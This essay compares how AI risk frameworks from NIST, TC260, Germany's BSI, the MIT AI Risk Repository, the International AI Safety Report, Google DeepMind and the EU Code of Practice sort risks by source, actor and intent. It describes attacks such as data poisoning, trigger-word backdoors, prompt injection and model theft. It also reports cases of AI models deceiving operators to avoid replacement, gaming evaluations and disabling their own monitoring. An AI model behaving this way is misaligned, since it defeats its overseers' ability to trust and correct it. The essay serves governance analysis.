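TC260 released version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, the most visible change to the classification was a third category, derivative risks. These are the wider social and environmental effects of using AI on a large scale, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and damage to education. They resemble the ecosystem risks in NIST's footnote because they can arise without any single fault or user being to blame. For example, a data centre can strain a region's water supply even when its models work properly and its customers use them responsibly.

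Loss of control moved to this new category, judging by Jiang's (2025) China Daily article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The passage about an AI competing with humanity for control now appears beside those on employment, electricity and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. This is an improvement in that TC260 no longer places the risk among the ways people apply AI, but it still does not treat the risk as a property of the technology. The new category is for effects that follow from widespread use, whereas a self-replicating AI might result from one laboratory's carelessness.

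Outside attacks probably stayed among the inherent risks. SESEC reports that the overall structure remained the same, and the main changes it lists don't include moving these attacks to another category.

A single entry can include both technical and human sources of risk, as weapons knowledge shows. Jiang reports that version 2.0 lists the "loss of control" over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons knowledge among real-world threats. TC260's explanation first cites training data that may contain the basics of such weapons and search tools connected to the model, then the terrorists who might exploit them. The developer is responsible for the data and the deployer may be responsible for the search tool, but the terrorist is the one who intends harm.

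Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make the distinction even less clear. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 warns both of defects that spread from a base model to everything built on it and of criminals who train their own "malicious models." A criminal who retrains a downloaded model is both using someone else's technology and making new technology. The harmful tendency would then be in the model's weights, just as an inherent flaw would be.

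Version 2.0 of TC260's framework introduced five levels of risk severity, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the level depends on the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent the AI is and the scale of its use. The source of a risk is not a factor, so an inherent risk and an application risk can have the same level.

A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) kept the three categories, though its English text now calls the third "secondary" as well as "derivative". TC260 explains in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also warns that models may improve themselves at a speed and in a direction that humans can neither foresee nor control. The new version has a separate appendix on managing agent risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that the framework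 lists agents and robots separately because what an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world. This reason concerns consequences, so it does not settle whether a harmful purchase by an agent comes from the technology or from the person who let it spend money.

### Proper use, misuse and attacks in Germany

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advises companies and public authorities considering generative AI. Its classification, set out in *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023) and last expanded in the January 2025 edition, divides 28 numbered risks into three categories "based on their origin": proper use, misuse and attacks.

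Risks R1 to R9 can arise during proper use, without any harmful intent from users. Some are faults in the output, such as hallucinations, biased images and insecure code. Others relate more to the supplier. Customers depend on the developer or operator to keep the model available and make it secure (R1), and the operator may read customers' inputs or train on them (R2). Automation bias (R8) is the tendency to trust convincing outputs too much. The category also includes model collapse (R9), in which a model's outputs become repetitive or incoherent. This problem may grow as developers train new models on AI-generated material.

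An honest user can encounter any of the nine "proper use" risks, so the category describes the user's intentions and gives little indication of where the fault lies. It is not equivalent to model-origin risk, because automation bias depends on a human habit and confidentiality depends on a company's policies.

Misuse covers risks R10 to R16, which include fake evidence, impersonation, help with planning crimes, and malware. R13 concerns people who use a model to identify someone from anonymised data, for instance by combining details in a redacted court decision with news reports. Alt and colleagues conclude that misuse exploits the model but is not an attack on it in the IT security sense, because the model performs its original function in all these cases. A fraudster who requests a convincing phishing email, for example, gets the kind of text the model was built to write.

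In an attack, someone targets the model or the data around it. Risks R17 to R28 fall into three groups:

- Poisoning attacks (R17 to R21) make a model malfunction or perform worse. An attacker can plant false material on websites that developers collect for training, alter the weights of a model that people share online, or slip a document into the files that a chatbot searches.
- Privacy attacks (R22 to R25) extract information, such as training data, system prompts or the workings of the model itself.
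- Evasion attacks (R26 to R28) use crafted inputs to produce behaviour that the operator does not want. Prompt injection belongs here.

### What separating attacks from misuse gains

Misuse and attack differ in who or what the wrongdoer targets. Suppose a criminal uses an image generator to forge a photograph for blackmail. The victim is the person in the picture, and the generator has worked properly. Now suppose someone tampers with the program that expands users' requests before they reach the generator, so that every picture contains a certain brand. Alt and colleagues describe this as a possible poisoning attack. The victims are the operator and its customers, and the system no longer does what they want.

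Making the system more robust would help against the tampering but not against the blackmailer, who might get better forgeries from a more reliable generator. NIST's grouping obscures this difference because its information security risk covers both criminals' use of AI to hack other people and their attacks on the AI itself, and the footnote puts all of it under misuse.

TC260 does separate AI-assisted hacking, which it counts as an application risk, from tampering with a model, which it counts as an inherent risk. But it puts tampering in the same category as accidental faults, whereas the BSI has a separate category for attacks. Separating tampering from accidental faults matters for testing. A model that learned from sloppy data will probably make mistakes that ordinary tests can find. But an attacker can poison a model so that it behaves normally until a particular word appears in the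 request, and Alt and colleagues call testing for such hidden behaviour a significant challenge. A company that treated both as data quality problems could easily stop testing too soon.

The BSI's categories also handle privacy more clearly than NIST's footnote. Privacy problems again appear in all three categories, but the BSI names and numbers each risk separately, so a company can tell which problem it has. R2 covers an operator reading customers' inputs, R13 a person identifying someone anonymized in a court decision, and R22 an attacker extracting training data.

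### Cases on the BSI's borders

Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from other text. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains the sentence "Delete your old emails", an assistant with access to the mailbox might delete them. Alt and colleagues count such an accident as an incorrect response during proper use (R3). If someone planted the sentence on purpose, it is an indirect prompt injection, and therefore an attack (R28). The weakness in the model and the damage can be identical in both cases. Only the intention of the person who wrote the web page differs, and the user may never learn what it was.

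R15 combines several causes in a single chain. An attacker searches online forums for unsolved programming problems and asks a model to recommend software packages for them. The model names a package that does not exist, and the attacker publishes malware under that name. When a programmer with the same problem asks the model for help, it recommends the same package, and the programmer installs it. The BSI classifies this as misuse because the attacker exploits the model's answers without altering the model. But the scheme also depends on a hallucination, which the BSI lists under proper use, and on automation bias, since the programmer must trust the recommendation. To the programmer, who did nothing improper, the event would look like a risk of proper use.

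In R16, the attacker targets the software around the model. Alt and colleagues give the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by having a model write a program and then running it. An attacker phrases a "problem" so that the model writes code that encrypts the site's database, and the site runs it. The BSI calls this risk "RCE attacks" (for remote code execution) but lists it under misuse, presumably because the model writes code as it is supposed to and the damage happens in the application that runs it. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that such cases often involve prompt injection, which they classify as an attack on the model.

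Model theft (R24) causes the opposite problem, because the BSI classifies it as an attack even though the model is still performing its original function. In the BSI's example, someone sends a large number of texts to a language model, collects the summaries and uses them to train a cheaper competitor. The model is summarising texts as requested, so a test based on its original function would classify the theft as misuse. Calling it an attack makes sense only if the test is whether the model itself is the target. That seems to be the better criterion, and it would also leave most of the other risks in their current categories.

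The BSI lists its countermeasures in one chapter and does not organise them by origin. It moved them there when it revised the document in April 2024, because some of them work against several risks, and added a table showing which measure helps with which risk.

### Where the three disagree

NIST, TC260 and the BSI all start from the technology and its use, but they identify the source of risk differently. In its footnote, NIST sorts risks by the kind of event that leads to harm: a malfunction, a misuse or a change in society. TC260's inherent risks are weaknesses in a component of the technology, regardless of who exploits them. The BSI considers people's aims and whether they use the model as a tool or attack it.

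The clearest example is tampering with training data, which the three frameworks classify differently. NIST places it under information security, and therefore under misuse. TC260's version 1.0 classes it as an inherent risk, and the BSI classes it as an attack. None of them disputes that an outsider acted deliberately and that the damage is now inside the model. NIST's label reflects the outsider's conduct, TC260's reflects where the damage is, and the BSI's reflects both.

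The frameworks also disagree about how to classify excessive trust in AI and dependence on it. NIST puts over-reliance and emotional entanglement under misuse. The BSI considers excessive trust a risk of proper use, and TC260 has treated emotional dependence as a derivative risk since version 2.0. The BSI's category seems to fit the hiring manager best, because the manager made an honest mistake that the draft's polish encouraged. Calling this misuse implies that the manager should have known better, and it draws attention away from the developer's part in making the output so convincing.

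Neither NIST's final list nor the BSI's has a separate entry for loss of control, and TC260 has already moved it once. A division between faulty technology and harmful use does not clearly cover a system that works well, is not being misused, and still does something its developer did not want. This could count as a technical fault, but only if someone can say what the system was supposed to do. The same difficulty arose under the 2011 bank guidance when a model had no single purpose.

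## Sorting by who acted and whether harm was intended

NIST, TC260 and the BSI classify poisoned training data differently because they give different weight to the location of the fault and to what people did. Other researchers classify risks by actor (who or what caused the harm) and intent (whether the actor intended the harm), regardless of the fault's location.

Knowing who acted doesn't tell us whether anyone intended the harm. The hiring manager who posts an unread draft harms an applicant by accident, and some researchers worry that AI systems could do harm in pursuit of their own goals. The two criteria are easy to confuse because "misuse" suggests a person who means harm, and "malfunction" suggests a machine with no aims.

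### The causal labels of the MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published taxonomies and labels each one by entity, intent and timing.

| Variable | Main labels | "Other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human or AI, depending on whose decision or action causes the risk | Some other cause, or an ambiguous one |
| Intent | Intentional if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one | The source does not make the intent clear |
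| Timing | Before deployment, or after training and deployment | The source gives no clear time |

Each risk gets one label per variable. If a source attributes a risk to both people and AI systems, the risk's entity is labeled "other". This keeps the categories from overlapping, but it puts these risks in the same category as those whose cause the source leaves unclear.

"Intentional" is broader here than "malicious" because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A publisher that replaces its writers with a chatbot expects them to lose their jobs, so the harm is intentional even if the publisher regrets it. Slattery and colleagues define "deployment" narrowly, as use by end users and not just by developers, so a model that a laboratory's own staff rely on every day could still count as undeployed.

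Slattery and colleagues adapted these labels from Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme, which they revised over three rounds of trial labelling. Yampolskiy separated causes outside the AI (on purpose, by mistake, or from the environment) from dangers that arise within it "independently". Only outside causes could be deliberate or accidental, so intent applied only to people. Slattery and colleagues made entity and intent separate variables, which added a category for AI systems that cause harm as an expected result of pursuing a goal.

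Three researchers labelled the risks. One person was responsible for each risk, and the team discussed cases where necessary. They followed the wording of the sources and tried not to infer what the writers had meant. They reasoned that any ready-made scheme can distort the ideas of writers who started from different assumptions, and that keeping to the exact wording limits the distortion.

The labels therefore record how writers describe a risk. Suppose one taxonomy contains the sentence "hiring models discriminate against women" and another contains "developers train hiring models on unrepresentative data". The first sentence points to AI and the second to humans, although both could describe the same product. In the March 2025 edition, 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination have the label "AI" and 15% have the label "human". Yet Slattery and colleagues write that human beliefs and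 behaviour shape every part of an AI system's design, development and deployment. For environmental harm, 48% of entries have the label "AI" and 31% have the label "human", even though people decide to build data centres and connect them to the grid. Presumably many sources simply say that AI uses a lot of energy.

In the latest edition, *The AI risk repository* (*Patterns*, 2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether independent users would choose the same labels. In a trial, two team members agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 documents, but that is little indication of whether they would agree on who caused a risk.

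### What the percentages count

The repository has grown considerably since its first edition.

| | First edition, 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 43 | 65 | 74 |
| Risks extracted | 777 | 1,612 | 1,725 |
| Entity: AI | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| Entity: human | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| Entity: other | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Intentional | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% | 35% |
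| Before deployment | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| After deployment | 65% | 62% | 62% |

The researchers assigned causal labels to 1,390 of the 1,612 risks extracted as of March 2025. They did not label 135 that had too little information or 87 that did not fit their definition of a risk.

The share of listed risks attributed to AI systems fell from half in the first edition to 41% by March 2025, apparently mainly because the collection had grown by 22 documents. One addition, a taxonomy by Marchal and colleagues (2024), contributed only risks that people cause intentionally. Another, by Ghosh and colleagues (2024), contributed only risks that AI causes, with no clear intent. Adding more taxonomies of either kind would change the shares again. A risk that appears in thirty taxonomies is also counted thirty times, and a taxonomy with many subcategories has more weight in the totals than one with few.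 The shares therefore don't measure how much of all AI risk AI systems cause.

The figures therefore summarize what people have written about AI risk. They don't show how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is, and Slattery and colleagues never claim they do. The survey is also limited by its sources, since 25 of the 65 documents in the March 2025 edition don't describe their methods in any detail.

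Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their 2026 edition that regulators could use the split to address the human share of risks through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. The labels depend too much on wording to support this use. If a source attributes discrimination to "the model", the remedy may still be to train the staff who choose its data. The same article also says that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance.

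The 2026 edition also changed the definition of "other" to explicitly include risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI rather than from either alone. The repository's public web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still had the older wording in June 2026. The new definition is an improvement, since a person and a system often cause harm together, but the category still includes risks whose cause is unclear. The share of "other" rose by only one percentage point. There may have been little for the new definition to capture, since Slattery and colleagues say that existing taxonomies rarely theorise such interactions explicitly.

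### Four combinations of actor and intent

Combining the labels for actor and intent gives four main types of risk. The shares below are approximate because they are sums of rounded figures from the March 2025 edition across all stages of deployment.

| | Expected harm | Unexpected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts | A fraudster clones an executive's voice to get a payment approved (23%) | An engineer pastes confidential code into a chatbot (11%) |
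| An AI system acts | A model deceives its operators to avoid being replaced (9%) | A model invents a qualification for a job advert (21%) |

The fraudster is the usual example of "misuse", where a person intends harm, and the invented qualification is the usual example of "malfunction", where an AI system causes harm unintentionally. These two categories hold about 44% of the labelled risks. In about 20%, a person causes harm unintentionally or an AI system causes it intentionally. For the remaining 36% or so, the actor, the intent or both are unclear.

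The example of the engineer comes from Samsung, whose employees accidentally leaked confidential company material to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for coding. If risks are divided only into misuse and malfunction, the leak fits neither category well, because the employees meant no harm and ChatGPT worked properly.

The grid works better for some subjects than for others. Writers mostly agree about cyberattacks and weapons, where 75% of entries describe people who cause harm intentionally, and about false information, where 66% describe AI systems that cause it unintentionally. They agree much less about privacy, where AI is the entity in 58% of entries and humans in 27%, which fits the many ways the same medical details can leak. "Other" is the most common label for the loss of human autonomy, at 45%. One could blame the person who delegates too many decisions, the system that takes them over,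 or neither.

A framework with only two categories loses important distinctions, as toxic content shows. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a survey by Wang and colleagues divides the risks of language models into "inherent" and "malicious use" and puts toxicity under malicious use. But in the repository's own March 2025 data, 82% of entries on toxic content list AI as the entity, and only 5% describe people who produce it intentionally. A chatbot can produce racist abuse because a user asked for it, but it can also do so when the user asked for a joke. If both cases share one label, someone has to decide which of them "toxicity" usually means. Labeling actor and intent separately makes them two risks that result in the same harm.

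### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks, and Bengio and colleagues assign its risks as follows:

- Malicious use covers AI-generated content for crimes such as fraud and blackmail, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
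- Malfunctions cover reliability problems, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

The first category combines a human actor with bad intent. The second has an AI system as the actor but does not separate expected from unexpected harm, so a chatbot that gets a date wrong and an AI that evades its operators both count as malfunctions. Treating loss of control as a malfunction at least connects the danger to how the system behaves, whereas TC260's framework has listed it first under application risks and later under derivative risks. The label may also mislead, because a system that evades its operators could be working very well by every other measure.

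Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. A single company that uses AI to write its adverts has little effect on the market for writers, but thousands of companies doing so could make it hard for young writers to find work. This could happen even if none of the companies had a faulty model or a harmful aim, which is the main argument for a third category. NIST's ecosystem risks and China's derivative risks are based on the same idea.

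The three categories have no obvious place for people who harm others by accident. The hiring manager's failure to check the draft is partly a reliability problem, since the model invented the qualification. It is also a case of automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a systemic risk, under human autonomy. NIST puts such over-reliance under misuse, and the BSI puts it under proper use. Calling it systemic makes sense if whole professions stop checking, but seems too broad for one manager's mistake.

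Manipulation also fits more than one category. Bengio and colleagues place it under malicious use and concentrate on people who use AI to deceive others. But they also describe products, including some AI companions, that developers have optimised to keep users engaged and that can foster psychological dependence without anyone intending it. They add that a system that has escaped control could use manipulation to avoid oversight. The same persuasive ability can therefore contribute to a malicious, systemic or malfunction risk, depending on who or what uses it and why.

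The size of each category is weak evidence of where AI risk comes from, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2026 edition leaves to other assessments. Several common examples of technical and social harm are therefore missing for reasons unrelated to their origin.

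### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use actor and intent to decide how to prevent harm. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider only harms severe enough to significantly harm humanity.

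| Area | Definition | Adversary | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user | Keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI | Train the model to behave as intended, and limit the damage if training fails |
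| Mistakes | The system directly causes harm without knowing that it will | None | Testing and other ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions between many people, organisations or systems, with no single party at fault | None | New norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with examples. A hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A system that gives its overseers a convincing answer it knows is wrong is misaligned. An AI agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it didn't know needed maintenance.

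The taxonomy groups risks this way because different adversaries call for different defences. To stop a hacker, a developer can restrict access to the model and look for suspicious requests. Those measures would do little against a system that is itself the adversary, so the proposed defence against misalignment, borrowed from computer security, is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy. In the power grid example, which has no adversary, it helps to test the agent, introduce it in stages or add a device that checks each action. Sorting by subject would hide these differences, because "cyber risk", for instance, could include the hacker, the untrustworthy insider and an honest programming error.

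The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of risk can make others worse. Shah and colleagues list improving the AI's capabilities as a way to reduce mistakes, since a better agent would be more likely to detect the worn transmission line. But a more capable model is also more useful to a hacker and more dangerous if it is misaligned. A company that recorded all failures as "AI errors" could reasonably buy a more capable model, which would make some of its risks worse.

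Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and leave gaps. In one of their examples, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. This is both misuse and misalignment, and they would mostly combine the defences for each. That is sensible for planning defences, since both sets can be used at once, but it would not help someone who has to enter the theft in a database under one heading.

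DeepMind's areas do not easily fit cases where the developer intends harm, probably because Shah and colleagues are describing what a well-meaning developer should guard against. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm that the developer did not intend. If a government trains a model to identify dissidents, and its police use it to do so, the users and the system are both doing what the developer wanted. The repository's labels easily classify this case as intentional harm by humans.

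According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI divides risks into four categories, which are misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. Most of these correspond closely to DeepMind's categories, but the framework lists loss of control, which is an outcome, where DeepMind lists misalignment as a cause. Loss of control can also result from misuse, for example if someone deliberately releases an AI system that nobody can shut down.

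### Whether an AI can intend harm

Critics can object that "intent" has no clear meaning when the actor is an AI. We judge people's intentions from what they say, what they knew and what they stood to gain, and we assume their minds are broadly like ours. That assumption is disputed for AI models. Calling an AI's action intentional may also obscure a human's intention. Slattery and colleagues give the example of an AI that is "intentionally programmed to act deceptively", where the intention is the programmer's.

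The matter is unsettled in the repository's data. Among entries about AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals or values, 49% describe an AI that causes harm intentionally and 7% one that does so unintentionally. Many of the rest leave the intent unclear. The question is difficult partly because it depends on whose expectations count. Suppose a developer rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the camera. This outcome is unexpected given the developer's goal but expected given the robot's, because its training favoured covering the camera.

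An experiment by Meinke and colleagues (2024) is harder to classify. The researchers told Claude Opus 3, a language model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators would replace it. In its written reasoning, the model considered being vague and playing dumb, and it then told the supposed managers that it was already the new model. This looks like a deliberate lie, but it could also be described as following instructions, since the researchers had told the model to defend its goal. Bengio and colleagues, who use the experiment as an illustration, cautiously call the behaviour "deceptive-like".

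DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes has the same problem, because it depends on what the AI "knows". Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, partly for brevity. It covers a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias and one that training has led to honestly believe some harmful action is good. This breadth makes hallucination hard to classify. If a model is 10% sure of someone's birthday but states the date as fact, it does not know that the date is wrong, but in some sense it has the information that it probably is. The false statement could be a mistake or a small case of misalignment.

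One reply is that "intent" can describe a pattern of behaviour without any claim about consciousness. A system that pursues a goal may well find a way around a safeguard, just as a chess program finds another route to checkmate when its opponent blocks the first. An overloaded transmission line does not respond to an engineer's repairs in this way. Developers can test for goal pursuit by changing the obstacles and checking whether the system still reaches the same result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Whatever we call this behaviour, a developer who treats it as a random fault will probably trust the test results too much.

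This reply gives a persuasive reason to plan for AI adversaries, but it is a weaker defence of using "intentional" as a database label. A developer can repeat a test under different conditions, but someone labelling a published risk usually has only a sentence or two to go on, and would be guessing at the inner workings of a system that may not exist yet.

### Causes without a single culprit

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected in 2019 that sorting risks into accidents and misuse hides their structural causes. When the AI agent overloads the power line, for example, sorting by actor and intent classifies the event as unintentional harm by an AI. But the grid operator may have connected the agent before it was ready because competitors had already cut their costs that way, and the regulator may have had no staff who could check it. In that case, retraining the agent might protect this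 power line, but the same pressures would remain, and another hurried operator could have a different accident.

Entries on competitive dynamics, such as developers racing to release models, make up only about 1% of the repository's March 2025 database. Of these entries, 68% are labeled "human" for the entity, while 42% are labeled intentional and 42% unintentional. The "human" label is correct in that people make the decisions in a race, but it makes the race look like a series of individual choices, when each developer may feel unable to slow down unless the others do too.

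Taxonomies usually respond by adding a third category. Bengio and colleagues add systemic risks, and Shah and colleagues, in the DeepMind paper, add structural risks. The two categories overlap but have different tests. A systemic harm must result from widespread deployment. A harm is structural if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. Two laboratories that skip safety tests to beat each other to a release could therefore create a structural risk before anyone has deployed anything.

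The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a third meaning. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the Act uses the term for general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. If one terrorist used one such model to make a biological weapon, the risk could be systemic under the Act because of its scale. Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use, and Shah and colleagues would call it misuse.

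Adding a separate category also addresses only part of the objection, because it covers harms with purely structural causes but misses the structural causes of ordinary accidents and crimes. A better agent, or a simple device that checked its actions, would have prevented the blackout. The blackout therefore counts as a mistake under DeepMind's test, and the classification doesn't record the competition that made the operator hurry.

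Another defence of the simpler division is that it directs people to causes they can address. A developer can retrain a model but cannot end competition between companies. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan largely because each one tends to need its own solution, and many depend on new norms or institutions. They argue that their technical work can still help, because if developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, governments could require models to follow rules too loosely worded to write as code.

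This defence is fair to a developer, but it makes the boundary important, because a narrower definition of misalignment moves more harms into the structural category, which no single developer has to address. Shah and colleagues restrict misalignment to cases where an AI knowingly goes against its developer's intent. They note that other researchers include more under alignment. Critch and Krueger (2020), for instance, write of "multi-multi alignment", which concerns many AI systems serving many people, and Shah and colleagues would count most harms from its failures as structural.

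It would probably be better to record structural pressures as an additional property of every risk, next to actor and intent. The blackout would then be classified as an unintentional harm caused by an AI and made more likely by competition and weak supervision. Chin (2025) partly does this. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, its framework characterises catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including entity and intent, and models the pathway by which each risk leads to harm. Such descriptions take longer to write and are harder to count, but they don't require a choice between the faulty agent and the rushed operator.

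## Harms that need both a model and a person

Most frameworks require a choice between the faulty agent and the rushed operator, and the choice isn't the same in all of them. The table categorizes six common risks under seven frameworks. A dagger (†) marks a category inferred from a framework's definitions. Where there is no dagger, the framework itself puts the risk, or an entry that plainly covers it, in that category.

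| | Hallucinated advice | Deepfake fraud | Confidential data pasted into a prompt | Prompt injection | Over-reliance | Agent exceeding its permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT CISR | Embedded, in most cases† | No clear place† | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted or embedded† |
| NIST | Technical | Misuse† | Any of three groups† | Misuse | Misuse | No clear place† |
| TC260 | Inherent and application | Application† | Application | Inherent† | Derivative† | No clear place† |
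| BSI | Proper use | Misuse | Proper use | Attack | Proper use | Proper use† |
| AI Risk Repository | AI, unintentional (most entries) | Human, intentional† | Human, unintentional† | Human, intentional† | Human, unintentional† | AI, intent unclear† |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | Malicious use | No clear place† | Malicious use† | Systemic | Malfunction† |
| Google DeepMind | Mistake† | Misuse† | No clear place† | Misuse or mistake† | Structural, if widespread† | Misalignment or mistake† |

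All of the DeepMind placements are inferences, and they show where much larger versions of these risks would go.

Deepfake fraud is the easiest of these harms to classify. Every framework that covers it attributes it to the people who use AI, although cloning a voice also requires a capable voice generator. The human label seems natural because the generator works as designed and the fraudster intends the harm. Hallucinated advice is nearly as easy to classify as a model-origin risk because the model has visibly made an error, even though someone has to believe the advice before it hurts anyone.

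The frameworks mostly disagree about harms that need both a weakness in the model and a choice by someone who meant no harm. Four frameworks explicitly classify over-reliance, and each gives it a different label, so this disagreement is not a guess based on their definitions. They similarly disagree about prompt injection, because an ordinary user unknowingly triggers it.

Pasted data is a milder case. The frameworks use different names for it, but most attribute it to an employee who was careless or did not know the rules. The agent column is weaker evidence because every placement in it is an inference. Several of these frameworks were written before companies made much use of agents.

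### Prompt injection and over-reliance

A successful prompt injection needs at least four things. An attacker has to write the hidden instructions. A user, or an agent working for one, has to give the model the document that contains them. The model has to treat the text as an instruction, and the system has to have enough access for this to do damage. The compromised template in the hiring example from van der Meulen and colleagues could do little harm, probably nothing worse than a strange job advert, if the manager's chatbot had no confidential material in its prompt and no connection to company files.

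As with poisoned training data, each framework covers a different part of this chain. The manager barely appears in any of the labels, which is fair because copying from a template is normal. DeepMind's definition of misuse fits this case badly because it treats the user as the adversary, and here the user is one of the victims.

Over-reliance is a mismatch between how much someone trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Slattery and colleagues use the term broadly to include inappropriate use in critical situations, such as a medical emergency. They add that criminals can exploit this trust to collect information or manipulate people.

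Over-reliance is a mismatch between a person's trust and a model's reliability, so a change in either can produce it. A hiring manager may stop reading the model's drafts closely after fifty good ones. Or a vendor's update may make the drafts worse while the manager reads as closely as before, so that a reasonable level of trust becomes excessive. Calling the second case a human failing seems wrong, but calling it a model failure leaves out the fact that a more suspicious reader would have been safe.

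In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out that whether false output misleads people depends on the setting, the user, and product features such as clear labels on synthetic content. Testing the model alone can measure how often it gets facts wrong, but measuring how often people believe the errors requires testing it with people.

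### Capability, propensity and affordance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) divides the sources of systemic risk from the most powerful models into three lists. It allows for sources that act together, so a risk need not be attributed to only the model or only a person. Developers can sign the code to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

A capability is something a model can do. The Code gives 14 examples, including breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, planning far ahead, using tools and evading human oversight.

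A propensity is something a model tends to do when nothing forces the outcome. The ten examples include hallucination, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, misalignment with human intent, and resistance to goal changes.

An affordance is something a model's access, tools and setting allow the model or its user to do. The third list includes the tools and physical systems a model can reach, how closely people supervise it, how the developer releases it, and how many people use it.

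Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug. The model's ability to write fluent medical prose is a capability, and its tendency to fill gaps with invented figures is a propensity. The clinic's decision to let patients read the answers before a nurse checks them concerns an affordance. A model that wrote clumsily might not have convinced the patient, one that left the gap unfilled would have given no dose, and a nurse might have caught the error.

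Capabilities and propensities need different tests. To find out whether a model can do something, testers push it as hard as they can, because a single success may be enough to show that it can. To find out whether it tends to do it, they need to see how often it does so under realistic conditions. Even a capability test involves assumptions about people. Developers who sign the Code agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, so a developer who expects only amateurs to misuse the model may test less thoroughly than one who expects professionals.

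When an agent exceeds its permission, all three sources are usually involved. The agent can use tools, it tends to read its instructions broadly, and someone has given it access to things it should leave alone. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported two cases from OpenAI in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfactory explanation, so the propensity behind it remains uncertain.

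The Code is less precise about people than about models. It has two detailed lists of model properties and a third list for nearly everything else, which covers affordances "and other systemic risk sources". The third list puts the number and motivation of malicious actors together with poor security for the developer's infrastructure, a model's vulnerability to people who strip out its safeguards, and "inappropriate use of the model". This imbalance is understandable in a document for developers, who can examine their models more easily than they can examine their customers.

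The Code also applies only to systemic risks, so it would not normally cover an employee who pastes one confidential memo into a chatbot. Within that scope, it corrects a common habit of judging models only by what they can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its explanation of the Code that developers must also examine a model's propensities and affordances. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, but misuse, reliability, autonomy and access to tools also influence them.

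### One model under two names

On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the versions differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release called the pair "two configurations" of one model.

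In the Code's terms, Fable and Mythos share their underlying capabilities but differ in what they allow a user to do. Fable may refuse a stranger's virology question, while Mythos may help a vetted vaccine laboratory with the same question. A description of the trained network alone would not predict both results, so the risk depends on more than the model.

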